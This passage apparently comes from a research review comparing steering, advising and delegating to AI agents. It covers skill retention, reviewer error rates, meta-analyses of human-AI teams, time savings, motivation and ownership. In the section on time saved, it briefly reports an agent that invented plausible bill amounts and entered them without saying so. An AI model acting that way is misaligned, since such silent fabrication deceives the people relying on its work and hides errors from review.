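Some comparisons that seem to show a loss of skill are weaker evidence. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But the researchers randomised only the cost of help, so slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. Typing a line helps people remember it, and a programmer can understand code without remembering it word for word. However, the students without AI also did better on the retention quiz as a whole, both immediately and later.

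Two trials in Fan's review followed people for longer and found opposite effects. In one, by Barcaui, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied without one. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

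The longest record covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI reliance in their practice histories. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved more slowly. The study didn't find this pattern among users on the rosters of two major student competitions, which provided results achieved without AI for comparison. Perhaps these competitors used AI to supplement their practice, while the others used it to replace practice. The competitors may also have been more talented or determined to begin with. Codeforces doesn't stop people from using AI in its contests, so its ratings are an imperfect measure of what people can do alone.

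### What workers report about their own thinking

Most of these participants were students or people doing a task for a researcher. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. Respondents described 936 real tasks, such as checking a leaflet for diabetic patients against hospital guidelines, and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. For each task, they also rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI.

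Respondents reported less effort in most cases. The share of cases with less effort was highest for comprehension, such as summarising and organising ideas (79%), and lowest for evaluation, which includes checking quality (55%). In 16% of cases, evaluation took more effort than before. Many respondents described a shift from finding information to verifying it, and from doing the work to directing it.

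People who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. The odds were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. Lee and colleagues say these correlations don't establish a cause. People may well think less about a task because it is easy, and trust the AI with it for the same reason.

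Self-report is good evidence of how work feels and why people skip a check. One sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to ponder the AI's answers. But self-report is poor evidence of skill. Someone who reports less effort may be thinking just as well with help, may have handed the thinking over, or may be describing how easy the whole task was. Lee and colleagues found that participants in their survey sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort in critical thinking. The survey didn't test whether participants could still do the tasks alone, so it can't show that AI had made them worse at thinking, though readers might infer that from its title.

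Lee and colleagues also warn against saving critical thinking for important tasks, because people who never practise it on minor ones may not manage it on the important ones. So checking a minor fact, such as a competitor's founding date, could help the analyst keep the skill needed to check a market size, even when the minor check isn't worth the time in itself.

### Whether steering protects skill

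Most of this evidence compares using AI with not using it, or compares people who chose different ways of using it, so it doesn't establish that people should steer AI systems to keep their skills. In the table, "Bastani and colleagues" refers to a trial, included in Fan's review, of about a thousand secondary-school students learning mathematics.

| Study | Automation or AI compared with none | Ways of using it compared |
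|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | No: all the pilots had used automation for years | By correlation with mind wandering |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after, not randomised | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised | Self-chosen |
| Bastani and colleagues | Randomised | Randomised: answers or hints |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* | No | Self-chosen |
| Lee and colleagues | Only in participants' own estimates of effort | No |

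In the Bastani trial, students who could get answers from an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. So the form of the help can matter a great deal. This finding may not carry over to steering an agent, though, because a student given a hint still solves the problem, while an analyst who steers an agent leaves most of the execution to it.

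Fan distinguishes the kind of help a system offers from how much of the thinking the person does. For example, a student can click through hints without thinking, while a programmer can take a finished answer apart to see how it works. Three of the experiments in Fan's review randomised the kind of help, but none randomised how much of the thinking people did. Fan therefore treats the idea that skill depends on who does the thinking as a strong candidate, but not as established.

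The programmer trial also shows why involvement alone may not be enough. The people who had the assistant repeatedly debug and check their code made between five and 15 requests each and took the longest, yet they scored lowest. They were checking and correcting, as people do when they steer, but the assistant worked out what was wrong. The two people with the highest average score had the assistant write all their code, which would usually be described as delegating, and then asked it questions until they understood the code.

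Steering probably preserves the skills it exercises. An analyst who plans every report practices planning, and one who traces a suspicious total back to the filings practices diagnosis. Neither gets much practice building an estimate from scratch. To check this, researchers would have to assign people to steer or to delegate for several months, then test each skill separately without the agent.

### Which skills oversight still needs

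Some skills are not worth preserving. Few analysts can still draw a chart by hand, and their clients are no worse off. Lee and colleagues list gathering information among the tasks that AI has made less necessary. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact syntax to matter less than designing a system, and they left code writing out of their quiz partly because an AI query can easily fix syntax errors. Their recordings support this distinction. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so the typing itself seems to have taught them little.

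The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, sets a much stricter standard for overseers, who must still be able to do the job without the AI. It raises the question of when a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them would stop noticing a strategic omission. The article offers no measurements of lawyers. Its standard combines two reasons for keeping a skill, which are to take over if the system fails and to judge its work while it runs.

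Being able to take over matters most when the work can't wait, as in a cockpit. An analyst whose agent is unavailable can usually wait a day or use another one, so being able to write a thirty-page report alone matters less as a backup. For endoscopists, the importance of unaided skill depends on how often they work without AI. If a hospital uses AI for every colonoscopy, the detection rate with AI matters more to patients than the unaided rate.

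Judging the work requires less than doing all of it, but it requires some of the same knowledge. For code, Shen and Tamkin list the ability to find errors, to read what a program does and to understand the concepts behind it. For the battery report, the equivalents would be tracing a wrong total to its source, following how an estimate leads to a recommendation, and knowing what counts as a sale. Knowing what counts as a sale may be the easiest to underestimate, since definition errors were the ones that the online workers checking emissions figures mostly missed.

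AI checkers may do much of the error-finding, leaving people mainly with judgement calls. But experienced analysts may have learned which choices matter partly by making the wrong ones on small reports, which firms are likely to delegate first.

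## Quality and speed under steering and under delegation

An analyst who reviews an agent's report will fix some of its errors, but may also change figures that were right. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of those errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. (In the earlier formula for whether a check is worth making, *c* was the cost of checking.) The final error rate is then

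*e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f*

The first term covers errors the reviewer leaves in, and the second covers errors the reviewer adds. Without review, the error rate stays at *e*, so review lowers it only when *e* is higher than *f/(c + f)*.

The table applies this to 1,000 figures. The reviewer is invented, and fixes 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct figures.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors left in | Errors added | Errors after review |
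|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 (12%) |
| 7.7% (break-even) | 77 | 31 | 46 | 77 (7.7%) |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 (5.7%) |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but removes 40% of the errors in the first row and nearly triples them in the last. The result is very sensitive to *f*, the share of correct figures the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer changed a figure only with a source in hand, and so lowered *f* from 5% to 0.5%, the break-even error rate would fall below 1%.

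Reviewers can overturn far more than 5% of a model's right answers. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment where people judged whether statements were truthful, with predictions from a model that was 90% accurate. Their judgments were only 76% accurate, so they must have overturned at least about 16% of the model's right answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Telling them how accurate and how confident the model was did not solve the problem.

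So far this counts all errors equally and treats the reviewer's time as free. If an error by the AI costs *A* on average, an error added by the reviewer costs *R*, and reviewing one output costs *t*, review pays when

*e × c × A − (1 − e) × f × R > t*

In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer fixes 12 errors and adds 49. The review is still worthwhile if the errors fixed are more than about four times as harmful as the errors added, and if the net benefit justifies the 33 hours it takes to check 1,000 figures at two minutes each. The most harmful errors may also be among those left in, since errors of definition are easy to miss.

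The formula describes correction, which is only part of steering. The analyst can also lower *e* before there is anything to review, by telling the agent at the start that leased batteries don't count as sales. The formula also doesn't apply to judgement calls.

### Comparing people and AI together with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older AI that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 420 papers. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

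| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of person alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people on average in both periods, but a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. These results are compatible because the second comparison sets a higher standard. The first row is relevant to a company that must have a person in charge for legal or safety reasons, and the second to one that could delegate the task.

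The 2024 average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
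| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference must come from what people did with its answers. People who know birds can presumably tell when the AI has misidentified one, which raises *c* and lowers *f*, whereas people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no good basis for overruling the AI.

The results also varied by type of task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose between set options (*g* = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = +0.19). The difference between the two was significant, but the gain itself was not distinguishable from zero and came from only 34 of the 370 results.

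Most of this evidence is about taking advice. In more than 95% of the 2024 systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the advised report. Only three experiments gave people and AI fixed parts of the task, and their combined result was inconclusive. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the combination, because nobody knows in advance whether the person or the AI will score higher, and part of the higher score may be luck.

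The 2026 analysis gives some support to dividing a task between people and AI. Experiments that did this showed better results against both standards. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in many other ways.

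The finding that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which is few for a collection of this size. Still, the results of two largely separate sets of experiments are in the same direction.

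### Randomly assigning people to steer

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of steering an agent. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and carried it out in a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned 248 people to edit the plan, supervise each step as the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. The table gives the share of correct results for three of the six tasks and for all six.

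| Task | Neither | Edited the plan | Supervised the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences across all six tasks were not statistically significant, but the three rows above them show opposite effects. People's edits lowered the quality of all three plans that started out perfect, including the alarm plan.

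The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them, and the task was certain to fail unless someone edited the plan. Few people managed to fix it. In the two groups that couldn't edit this plan, at least 80% of people said they trusted it. The trip plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who supervised the steps could catch this.

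Steering therefore helped when the agent had made a mistake at the stage where people were involved, and could do harm when it hadn't. It also made the tasks more demanding, and people who both planned and supervised reported a heavier load. However, these people were following someone else's instructions, which the agent could also read. An analyst may understand a client's wishes better than the agent does, and this is one of the main things an analyst could add, but the people here had no client.

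Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game. The 243 participants played in groups of three. Players held coloured chips with private values and took turns offering trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor proposed a move that the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

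In an earlier study, groups without AI captured 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trading. The right-hand column shows how much each kind of help added to that.

| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None | 21% | |

People preferred the Advisor by a wide margin, but groups with the Delegate earned the most. Many who preferred the Advisor mentioned keeping control. So preference is a poor guide to which arrangement performs best, though players weren't told how good the AI was and may have had no reason to trust it with their money.

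The Delegate's advantage is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract calls the increase significant, but the *p*-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The comparison also relies on groups from the earlier study, which the researchers had not randomised together with the new ones. Turns lasted 60 seconds, and the AI took about ten of those to respond, so people with an Advisor or a Coach had little time to think about its suggestions, unlike an analyst with a week to finish a report.

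Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a "human filter", meaning that people with an Advisor or a Coach ignored or weakened good proposals. Some evidence supports this. Advisor users changed 29% of the offers they asked for, more often reducing the size of the trade than increasing it, and only 30.5% of Coach users changed an offer after feedback.

But the accepted trades that began with an AI proposal were worth almost the same with the Advisor (3.20) and the Delegate (3.29), and were about equally common. Most of the gap came from offers that people made by hand, which were worth 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's offers improved the market for everyone. They also acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was giving up control, in which case some of the Delegate's apparent success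 was due to the skill of people who didn't use it.

### When people choose how much to delegate

In ordinary work, people decide for themselves how much to delegate to AI. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes what 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did when they could use GPT-4 as they liked. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* explains that the consultants had interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company. They had to recommend one brand for investment in a memo to the chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was.

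| Group | Share of consultants | Way of working | Nearest version of the market report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis and asked the AI for specific help | Advised |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with the AI at every stage, questioning and redirecting it | Steered |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave the AI the whole task and made few or no changes | Delegated |

Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote similarly persuasive memos, while self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. By contrast, 44% of self-automators submitted the AI's output unchanged.

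The result for cyborgs is the most relevant to steering because they were involved throughout and often challenged the AI. They were still less accurate than people who used it less. Some asked it to check its own work and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer. Questioning an AI is a weak check unless the user also examines the data separately.

The consultants sorted themselves into these groups, so the differences may come from the people rather than from how they used the AI. Someone who already knows how to compare three brands has less need to ask the AI to do it, and would probably pick the right one more often anyway. The study of 20 professionals working with flawed data has the same problem. Candelon and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to encourage centaur behaviour when accuracy matters. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test what happens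 when a company tells a self-automator to work like a centaur. It also included only about 34 centaurs.

A larger experiment randomised whether people had an AI partner, though not how much they delegated to it. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Each team had 40 minutes.

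People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. But a pair of people still made about a third more ads in total than one person with an AI, so the result doesn't show that the AI was worth more than a human colleague. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added to what one person could do.

Independent raters scored the AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images slightly lower. The AI teams' texts were also more alike. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report.

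In Ju and Aral's study, people making ads left 58% of the writing to an AI partner, while the average in a human pair is 50% by definition. Those who delegated more produced better text but not better images, and their ads were more alike. The study did not randomise the amount of delegation, so differences in people's habits or abilities may explain these patterns. The difference between text and images is consistent with delegation improving the parts of a job that the AI does well. A company that wants twenty distinct ads may care more about the loss of variety than about slightly better wording.

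### How much time people save

An agent can finish a task faster than a person and still cost the person time. If *m* is the time the person would take alone, delegation saves time only when

*i + k + p × r < m*

where *i* is the time spent instructing the agent, *k* the time spent checking, *p* the chance that the result needs repair and *r* the time a repair takes. Suppose the analyst could write the section on competitors in four hours. Instructing the agent takes 15 minutes, checking takes an hour and a half, and a repair takes three hours. If the draft needs repair 40% of the time, delegation takes just under three hours on average. If it needs repair 80% of the time, delegation takes slightly longer than writing the section by hand.

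For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 experienced freelancers for 16 tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page, and logged their screens and keystrokes. The freelancers could use any AI tools they liked, so the results don't reflect a single model. About a quarter used AI. Those who used it for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than people who used none, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower. The second group spent extra time reviewing and debugging the AI's output.

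This result supports steering, but it rests on very few people. A quarter of the 48 workflows is about 12, and three-quarters of those used AI only for steps, which leaves about three that used it for the whole task. Wang and colleagues also note that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over everything. These people might have been slow anyway, especially at checking. The study plausibly explains how delegation can waste time, but it gives no usable estimate of how often it does.

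The researchers also gave the same tasks to agents working alone, including ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. But they succeeded much less often, and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. In that case *k* is large, because the analyst has to check every amount against the original bill to find out whether any are false.

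A small human intervention where an agent is stuck can change the result. In one demonstration, the agent Manus had failed a data analysis because it couldn't navigate to the files. After a person collected the files, Manus completed the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. However, the researchers chose a task where they already knew what had blocked the agent, and in practice much of the work is finding that out.

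AI can also shorten the checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on an assistant for reviewing legal cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. The reviewers made the decisions, so this is evidence for AI advice rather than delegation.

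Elapsed time can also differ from the working time a person loses. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, watched ten professional designers while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a canvas they could all see. Some used the time to collect reference images or prepare the next section. Such a designer loses very little working time during an hour of the agent's work, but could lose most of an hour spent waiting for approval requests.

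### Why feeling faster isn't good evidence

Many claims about time saved come from people's own estimates. To make one, people have to compare how long the task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. They are likely to remember the draft that appeared in two minutes more clearly than the dozen short checks that followed. Lower effort can also feel like higher speed, and waiting may not feel like work. The estimates also do not include time spent fixing errors that a colleague or client finds later.

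Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found a large gap between perceived and actual speed. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. The models were from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But people's difficulty in judging their own speed doesn't depend on the model, so a survey today could still overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on speed. Logging start and finish times, including time spent on repairs, takes little effort and avoids most of these problems.

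### What better models change

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best available, and a stronger model would affect each result differently.

| Study | Model | What a stronger model would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | More plans would start out perfect, so editing would more often do harm |
| Candelon and colleagues | GPT-4 | Self-automators would pick the right brand more often |
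| Ju and Aral | GPT-4o | The disadvantage in images could shrink |
| Wang and colleagues | Workers' own choice of tools | Less debugging, so whole-task use would slow people down less |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, if people still preferred to keep control |

In the review formula, a better model lowers *e*, which favours leaving its output alone. For the invented reviewer from the start of this section, a fall in *e* from 20% to 5% would make review harmful. The reviewer's *c* could also fall because errors had become rare. A fall from 60% to 30% would raise the break-even error rate from 7.7% to about 14%. But reviewers who learn that the AI is usually right may stop changing correct answers. Review would then have little effect on quality and would mainly take up time.

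Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could improve on the accuracy of a more recent model. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, science and deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to only about 78%.

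The researchers' method handed a question to people when the model's confidence was low. It reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The model's confidence was about the same when it was wrong as when it was right, so it didn't show where people could help. The questions that were hardest for the model were also hard for people, who got 28.4% of them right unaided. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised this to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than caught mistakes.

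The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions were written for specialists. An analyst working in their own field should be right more often when the model is wrong, as the bird experiment suggests. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger ones will make fewer errors for people to catch.

Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about can work better when its uncertainty helps predict its errors. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this approach was 3% more accurate than the AI alone. Showing the human raters everything the AI assistant had produced made the results worse.

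The number of errors left after review depends on which figures the reviewer checks. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 figures wrong and flags 100 as doubtful, including 12 of the wrong ones. About 17 errors remain if the hypothetical reviewer checks only the flagged figures, and 57 remain if the reviewer checks all 1,000. If the flags were placed at random, the flagged figures would contain only two errors, and reviewing them would add more errors than it removed.

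A more accurate model can still lead to more errors if people use it to produce more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limiting AI output in high-risk fields, gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to prepare. If better screening halves its error rate, the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications. Similarly, an analyst who delegates three reports in the time one used to take has three times as many reports that could contain errors, and less time to review each.

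AI systems can do some of that reviewing, but they have their own *c* and *f*. The best model found 99% of the known errors in policy evaluations, which is a value of *c*. How much such a checker improves a nearly correct report also depends on how often it objects to something correct, and on whether the agent or the analyst then changes it.

As models improve, steering will probably help less by correcting errors and more by giving the agent information it can't find itself. An analyst may know, for example, that the client has already ruled out leasing, or that the board distrusts long forecasts. These experiments provide little evidence of how much such information helps, because participants in most of them had almost no relevant information that the AI couldn't also have.

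## Satisfaction, motivation and ownership

Players in the bargaining game preferred the Advisor, although groups gained most with the Delegate. That preference can reflect several feelings about the work. An analyst who delegates the home battery report might be pleased with the thirty pages, bored after checking them for an afternoon, reluctant to write the next report without AI, and unsure whether this one is theirs.

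### Four things to measure

Each of those reactions corresponds to something researchers can measure separately:

| Measure | What it concerns | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the result | The finished work | Ratings of how pleased people are with it |
| Enjoyment of the process | The time spent working | Ratings of how enjoyable or boring the task was |
| Intrinsic motivation | Wanting to do a task for its own sake | Agreement with statements about interest, or whether people carry on when nobody requires it |
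| Psychological ownership | The feeling that a piece of work is one's own | Agreement with statements such as "this felt like my own work" |

"Satisfaction" is the least precise of these terms. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) asked students who had written stories with AI how satisfied they were with the writing process, the AI's help, and the assigned way of working with it. None of these questions was about the story itself, so a student could have liked the story and still reported low satisfaction.

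In an experiment by Lee, Yin and Jia, professionals did writing tasks in one of three ways: without AI, by drafting first and then refining the text with AI, or by copying what the AI wrote. HR Dive reports that copying lowered people's sense of ownership by 20% compared with writing without AI. It also lowered their confidence in their own ability and their sense that the work was meaningful by 10% each. Yet the people who copied enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome. A manager who asked only about satisfaction or only about ownership would therefore miss part of the effect.

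Yin, one of the researchers, told Penn State that employees who rely passively on AI will in the long term feel "very alienated from their work". The experiment measured how people felt about short writing tasks, so this is a prediction, and the extra enjoyment might not last.

### How much control people need

The best-known evidence that control helps comes from forecasting. In 2018 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people predicted things such as students' test scores and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts. This improved their predictions, because the model forecast more accurately than they did.

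People who could adjust the model's forecasts by only a few points were about as willing to use it as people who could adjust them further. People who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the forecasting process than those who could not, and more likely to choose the model again.

This is encouraging for steering, because it suggests that a little control can make people much more willing to accept help while giving them little opportunity to spoil good output. But it also means that satisfaction is poor evidence of real influence. If an agent lets the analyst change the forecast growth rate by half a percentage point and decides everything else, the analyst may be quite content, but the client will get almost the same report as under full delegation.

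Adjusting a number takes seconds, whereas steering a report can take hours. Hosanagar and Ahn tested a longer task. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day, and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements for the second story:

| Arrangement | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI, with the student approving or rejecting | AI, with the student approving or rejecting |
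| Human Creativity | Student | AI, with the student approving or rejecting |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

Students in the Human Confirmation group gave lower ratings than the other two groups for satisfaction with the process, its flexibility and its effectiveness. In their written reflections, they also expressed less pride in the story and less of a sense of partnership with the AI. One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story." The other students were more involved, but total writing time was similar in all three groups.

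The Human Creativity and Copilot groups did not differ detectably in pride or partnership. An analyst who chooses the questions and the outline, then leaves the drafting to the agent, might therefore keep most of the satisfaction of working with it throughout.

The evidence is less clear than that summary suggests. In the Human Confirmation group, ratings of flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, on a seven-point scale. But Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant difference between this change and the changes in the other groups. Readers also judged that the stories had got worse under Human Confirmation compared with Copilot, so some of the students' dissatisfaction may reflect disappointing stories.

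Hosanagar and Ahn attribute the differences in satisfaction to a basic desire for agency and creative ownership, so they expect the differences to persist as AI improves. They may be partly right, but a better model would presumably remove the part of the difference that came from flat or incoherent writing.

The study's version of delegation was also unusually strict, because the researchers told students in the Human Confirmation group not to contribute ideas at any stage. Choosing to hand over a task, knowing you could step in, is a different experience. An analyst who delegates a dull section on tax rules, for example, exercises control by deciding to delegate it.

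Outside the laboratory, people who challenge AI also report more ownership. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a Middlesex University study of 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States. Those who questioned the AI's output or added their own research felt more confident and had a greater sense of authorship. This is a correlation, and people who are already confident may be more willing to challenge AI.

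### The drop in motivation came on the next task

Experiments published in 2025 by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues seem to show that working with AI makes people bored. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%.

In the experiments, about 3,500 people did short tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both without AI. Braun describes the fall in motivation as a loss of desire to do a task without AI once people have used it. The result therefore concerns the work that follows AI use, and doesn't show that people were bored while using AI.

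The researchers attribute this to people feeling disconnected from a task when they are not fully in charge of the output. That feeling might begin during the first task and carry over to the second. Contrast is another possible explanation, since writing an email unaided may feel tedious after producing a performance review with AI in a couple of minutes, even if the email is no duller than usual. The comparison that Braun describes can't separate these explanations because nobody used the AI for both tasks. People who did so should lose interest in the second task if the AI itself drains motivation, but not if the cause is contrast.

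The researchers suggest, among other things, that organisations alternate between AI-assisted and independent tasks. But motivation fell when people moved from an assisted task to an independent one, and alternating repeats that move. Alternating could still preserve skills, and making the independent tasks more engaging, which the researchers also suggest, might offset the loss of motivation. If an analyst delegates the data gathering on Monday and writes the recommendation alone on Tuesday, the analyst would be less motivated when writing the recommendation, which is the part that most needs their effort.

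The percentages are also hard to interpret, because people rate motivation and boredom on scales, and a percentage change depends on where the scale starts. For example, if someone's motivation falls from 5.0 to 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, that is an 11% fall, but it would be 14% if the same scale ran from 0 to 6. If their boredom rises from 2.0 to 2.4, that is a 20% increase, although it is a smaller change in points than the fall in motivation. The 20% loss of ownership in the experiment by Lee, Yin and Jia is hard to interpret for the same reason.

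People can also lose interest without losing any control. Brookings describes an experiment in which participants judged the same slogans more harshly when they were labelled as AI-made. With the label, participants also found the task slightly less meaningful and wanted to put noticeably less effort into it, even though they had not worked with an AI. If knowing that AI is involved is enough to reduce effort, giving people more checkpoints may not restore it.

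### Deciding without owning

An experiment in preparing for a negotiation found that control over a piece of work and ownership of it do not always go together. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to represent a fictional aid organisation that wants to deliver food to a refugee camp. A local militia member controls access to the camp and wants, among other things, rations for the militia. Participants had 15 minutes to read 15 documents and prepare, and then answered written questions about each side's aims, its limits and a possible deal.

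The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four interfaces. One had only the documents and a notepad, and another added a chat assistant. The other two organised the analysis under headings that professional negotiators use. In the prefilled version, the AI had completed the analysis before the person began. In the interactive version, the analysis started empty and grew as the person asked questions. The person could accept or reject later changes.

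Participants rated their sense of deciding and their ownership on seven-point scales. The last column gives the share of relevant points that their written answers covered.

| Interface | Sense of deciding | Ownership | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and notepad | 5.04 | 5.91 | 26.5% |
| Chat assistant | 5.11 | 5.52 | 28.8% |
| Prefilled analysis | 5.12 | 5.23 | 29.8% |
| Interactive analysis | 5.11 | 5.10 | 33.0% |

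Ownership was lower with AI than without it, and lower with the two organised versions than with chat, but the sense of deciding did not change. The questions help explain this difference. The study measured the sense of deciding with statements about the process, such as "I had control over how I prepared my negotiation answers," and ownership with statements about the product: whether it felt like the person's own work, whether they felt responsible for its content, and whether it reflected their own reasoning. People using the interactive version chose what to examine, but the AI wrote much of what ended up on the page.

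The extra involvement in the interactive version brought no detectable gain in ownership. Average ownership was lowest in that version, which is surprising if involvement creates ownership, but it was only 0.13 points below the prefilled version, and the gap could easily be due to chance. People did find preparing with the interactive version less effortful than with the prefilled one, perhaps because they could take in the analysis a piece at a time.

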